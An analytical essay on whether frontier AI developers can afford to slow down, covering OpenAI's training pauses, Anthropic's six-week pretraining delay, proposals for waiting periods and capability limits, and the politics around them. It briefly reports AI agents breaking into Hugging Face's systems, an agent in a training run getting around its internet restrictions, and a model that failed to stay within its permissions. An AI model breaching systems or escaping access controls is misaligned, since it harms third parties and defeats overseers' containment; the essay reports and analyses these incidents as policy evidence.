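OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It announced on 18 August that the pause had lasted two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Preparations for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, evidently continued, because OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. The commercial cost of slowing down was therefore probably small. METR and other outside investigators reported on the break-in, but the public knows about the pause only from OpenAI.

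On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and, within days, said it would pause all other training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use until it was confident in additional safeguards. It set no end date, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had presumably lifted most of the pause within two months. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company later said it had paused at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also said it had been making such decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards.

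On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. This was a more direct test of whether a developer will act on evidence of poor alignment than Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which was based on what people might do with the model. OpenAI did act, but outsiders have not seen the internal tests, and customers had a newer version within about two months of the report.

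Both of OpenAI's pauses followed security failures that did limited harm, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan calls for slowing down before a system becomes dangerous. A developer that slows down only after an incident is relying on the first serious one being small enough to survive.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic's latest delay put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company moved the start from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Amodei, no security incident prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic intends to wait longer if it is not satisfied with the improvements by January.

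Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Smaller-scale research has continued, which Amodei says will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

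Sales also continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But the company has delayed the general release of some newer models until it is better at detecting misuse.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading companies are so close together. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, gives this some support by observing that OpenAI's latest figures show no ceiling on what pretraining can achieve. If larger runs had stopped producing better models, a company would lose little by postponing one.

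Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The strongest evidence it offers for the delay is Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, which told investors that the company had recently postponed a pretraining run "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But the prospectus doesn't establish how much the postponement cost or how much safer the model will be.

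### How the delays compare with the leads

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the median stay at the top lasts about seven weeks. That figure depends partly on when companies choose to release their models, so the leader's internal lead could be longer or shorter. Amodei estimates leads of a few months over other American companies and six to twelve months over Chinese models, and says leads are rarely longer. The table compares three delays with leads of seven weeks (Epoch AI's figure), three months (over other American companies) and six months (the low end of Amodei's range for China).

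| Delay | Length | Share of a 7-week lead | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in training | 2 weeks | 29% | 15% | 8% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | 86% | 46% | 23% |
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos | About 17 weeks | 243% | 131% | 65% |

These shares overstate the effect of the delays, because the companies kept doing other research. Even so, six weeks is most of the time a company typically stays in first place, but less than a quarter of the American lead over China. If the American companies all waited, they could probably pause for several months without a Chinese company overtaking them. One company alone cannot rely on that lead, because another American company would move into first place. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore more plausible for a country than for a company, and it depends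 on somebody being able to make all the country's developers wait.

It is harder to say whether a leading developer can slow down for long enough. In Gan's scenario, safety researchers with every available chip need 2.9 months to halve the danger from a model. Six weeks would reduce it by a little over a quarter, and Anthropic did not give them every chip. These figures are as much invented as measured, but they suggest that a delay that feels very long to a competitor may be short for the safety work it is meant to allow.

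Developers have also been more willing to postpone a release than training. Responding to Amodei's September essay, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying a release gives people time to repair their software, but to give alignment researchers more time, a developer must also delay its own use of stronger models.

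### Asking for a way to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a joint statement that eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Pachocki, Legg, Sutskever and Leike. The signatories warned that once AI research is automated, capabilities might grow faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

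Some of the signatories run AI companies and could slow their own work, but they say in the statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a personal comment, called the race deadly and said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, thought the effort would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

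Nearly half of the letter's first 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, and almost all the others at OpenAI, Google or Meta. The letter is good evidence that many people at these companies want a way to slow down, but the companies are all American. IFP, an American think tank, responded with a policy report that recommends using the US government's AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification methods. With those methods ready, the two governments could agree to a slowdown quickly if they ever wanted one.

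Amodei made his own proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted each leading company to let in independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on runaway progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He was not asking companies to stop training models, and *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, by Anderson Morris, quotes him as writing that progress would "still seem fast".

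According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*, Amodei acknowledged that competition law might prevent companies from coordinating without the government's help. He described several levels of international agreement, starting with the easiest: a ban on clearly dangerous uses, then joint testing before release, then a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He thought a broad slowdown or pause was unlikely in the near future, because countries could not easily verify it and one of them might cheat.

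### A speed limit on self-improvement

In the November essay, Amodei proposed making part of this law. He wants developers at or near the frontier to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. He also wants compulsory testing by a government agency or a licensed third party, and permanent access for independent evaluators. If a model reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

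Amodei's most unusual suggestion is to require a company that trains a model that greatly advances the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has begun a 14-day trial that exempts work on safety and security.

A waiting period limits how often one model can help to build the next. A 14-day wait allows this at most 26 times a year, a 60-day wait six times, and a 90-day wait four times. Two weeks would hardly slow a developer whose model generations take half a year, but would slow it a great deal if AI shortened them to days. A fixed wait would set a minimum length for the shrinking intervals in the young Yudkowsky's calculation.

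The rule has gaps. A company could keep using its older models to improve capabilities during the wait, so progress would continue at the speed those models allow. Alignment research can also make a model more useful, as happened with ChatGPT's training method, and in the 14-day trial Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei doesn't say anyone checks that the two-week wait is observed or publishes a record of which jobs used the new model. An evaluator with an employee's access could check the wait and publish the record, so the proposal for embedded evaluators matters as much as the length of the wait.

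### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the plan to the essay Pachocki had published eight days earlier.

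OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress, although competitors could learn from the figures.

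Perplexity is easy to measure and harder to dispute than a researcher's opinion, but developers would have to test their models on the same text and adjust for differences in how the models split it into tokens. It also reflects pretraining more than the later training that taught models such as o1-preview to reason, which may not help them predict ordinary text at all. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore miss a large jump in capability.

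Amodei's 60-day waiting period is easier to enforce, since anyone with access to a company's records can check whether it waited. OpenAI's thresholds would respond better to danger, because a developer that still couldn't monitor its models would have to wait longer than one that could. But OpenAI hasn't specified a numerical threshold, a timetable or a body to enforce the limits, so its proposal doesn't yet restrict anyone. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as wanting shared standards to avoid "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

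### What the leaders stand to gain

The companies proposing these rules also stand to profit from them. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called this position convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue during a pause while its competitors could not advance.

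The stock market listing made such suspicions worse. Before it, Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay to investors as a business risk, but once the company had raised $81.3 billion, Amodei presented the same delay as an example for others to follow. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning his essay appeared, but concedes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise can't be credited to the essay. The essay also advertised what Claude could do. Amodei mentioned that it had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News links that remark to a fall in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday.

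Nobody has shown that Anthropic timed the delay to help its share price. The October disclosure is some evidence against this, since a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to start by burying the news among its risk factors. A delay of this size was compatible with a very successful listing, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if slowing down threatened the company's survival.

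David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. In remarks that appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted that developers would queue for government approval of their models as drivers queue for a licence. Amodei's rules would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which would protect a small company until it became a serious challenger. It would then have to pay for the same tests and evaluators as its richest competitors, and face the same delays. That is a real burden, but it would be odd to exempt a company with a dangerous model because it was new.

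A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, gives critics better evidence. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than fifty people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden several kinds of state law. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, a position that Mowshowitz strongly supports. Anthropic may have changed its mind under criticism, but its lobbyists' next draft will be better evidence of that than either essay.

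Calvin's list of complaints also includes computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business from before his call for pacing, and agreed that the company could have handled the comment better. If Anthropic believes the comment, it can never give up its whole lead, because it would lose its ability to help as soon as a rival caught up. Amodei allows in a footnote that a company can raise standards from behind, which is more compatible with slowing down.

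### Rivals, Beijing and the White House

Google did not slow down while its competitors were publishing these proposals. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of which Google says ranks first on an index of coding ability. A company that waits voluntarily has to watch its competitors release new models, and its shareholders will ask why it is waiting. Amodei answers that only a law can make everyone comply. The Freedom Bunker page also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who objects that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

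A U.S. law would not bind China, whose officials have reason to be suspicious of proposals to slow down. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, and he says the export controls let democracies negotiate from a position of strength. Chinese officials may well hear this as a request to go slower from a competitor that intends to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once it had plainly lost. The chip controls probably lengthen the American lead, and so the time available for safety work, but they may also make China less willing to join the agreement that would make the lead unnecessary. In September the two governments did agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which requires much less trust than a limit on the pace of development.

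Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. On Amodei's figures, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of a six-month lead if it delayed American developers by the full period. The United States would still be ahead after one such wait, but it could keep its lead through repeated waits only if Chinese developers also slowed down or American companies made up the lost time between waits.

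President Trump has so far refused to impose limits. In September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that month vowed never to "stifle" the industry. The accord he signed with six technology companies on 29 September is voluntary and has no legal force. His opponents gained ground in November's elections, which Puel says Trump lost over AI, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington shifts. But Tech Trenches found no bill, sponsor or committee behind Amodei's speed limit. If Congress did pass one, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Anthropic will probably have to decide in January, without any such law, whether its next model is safe enough to start training.
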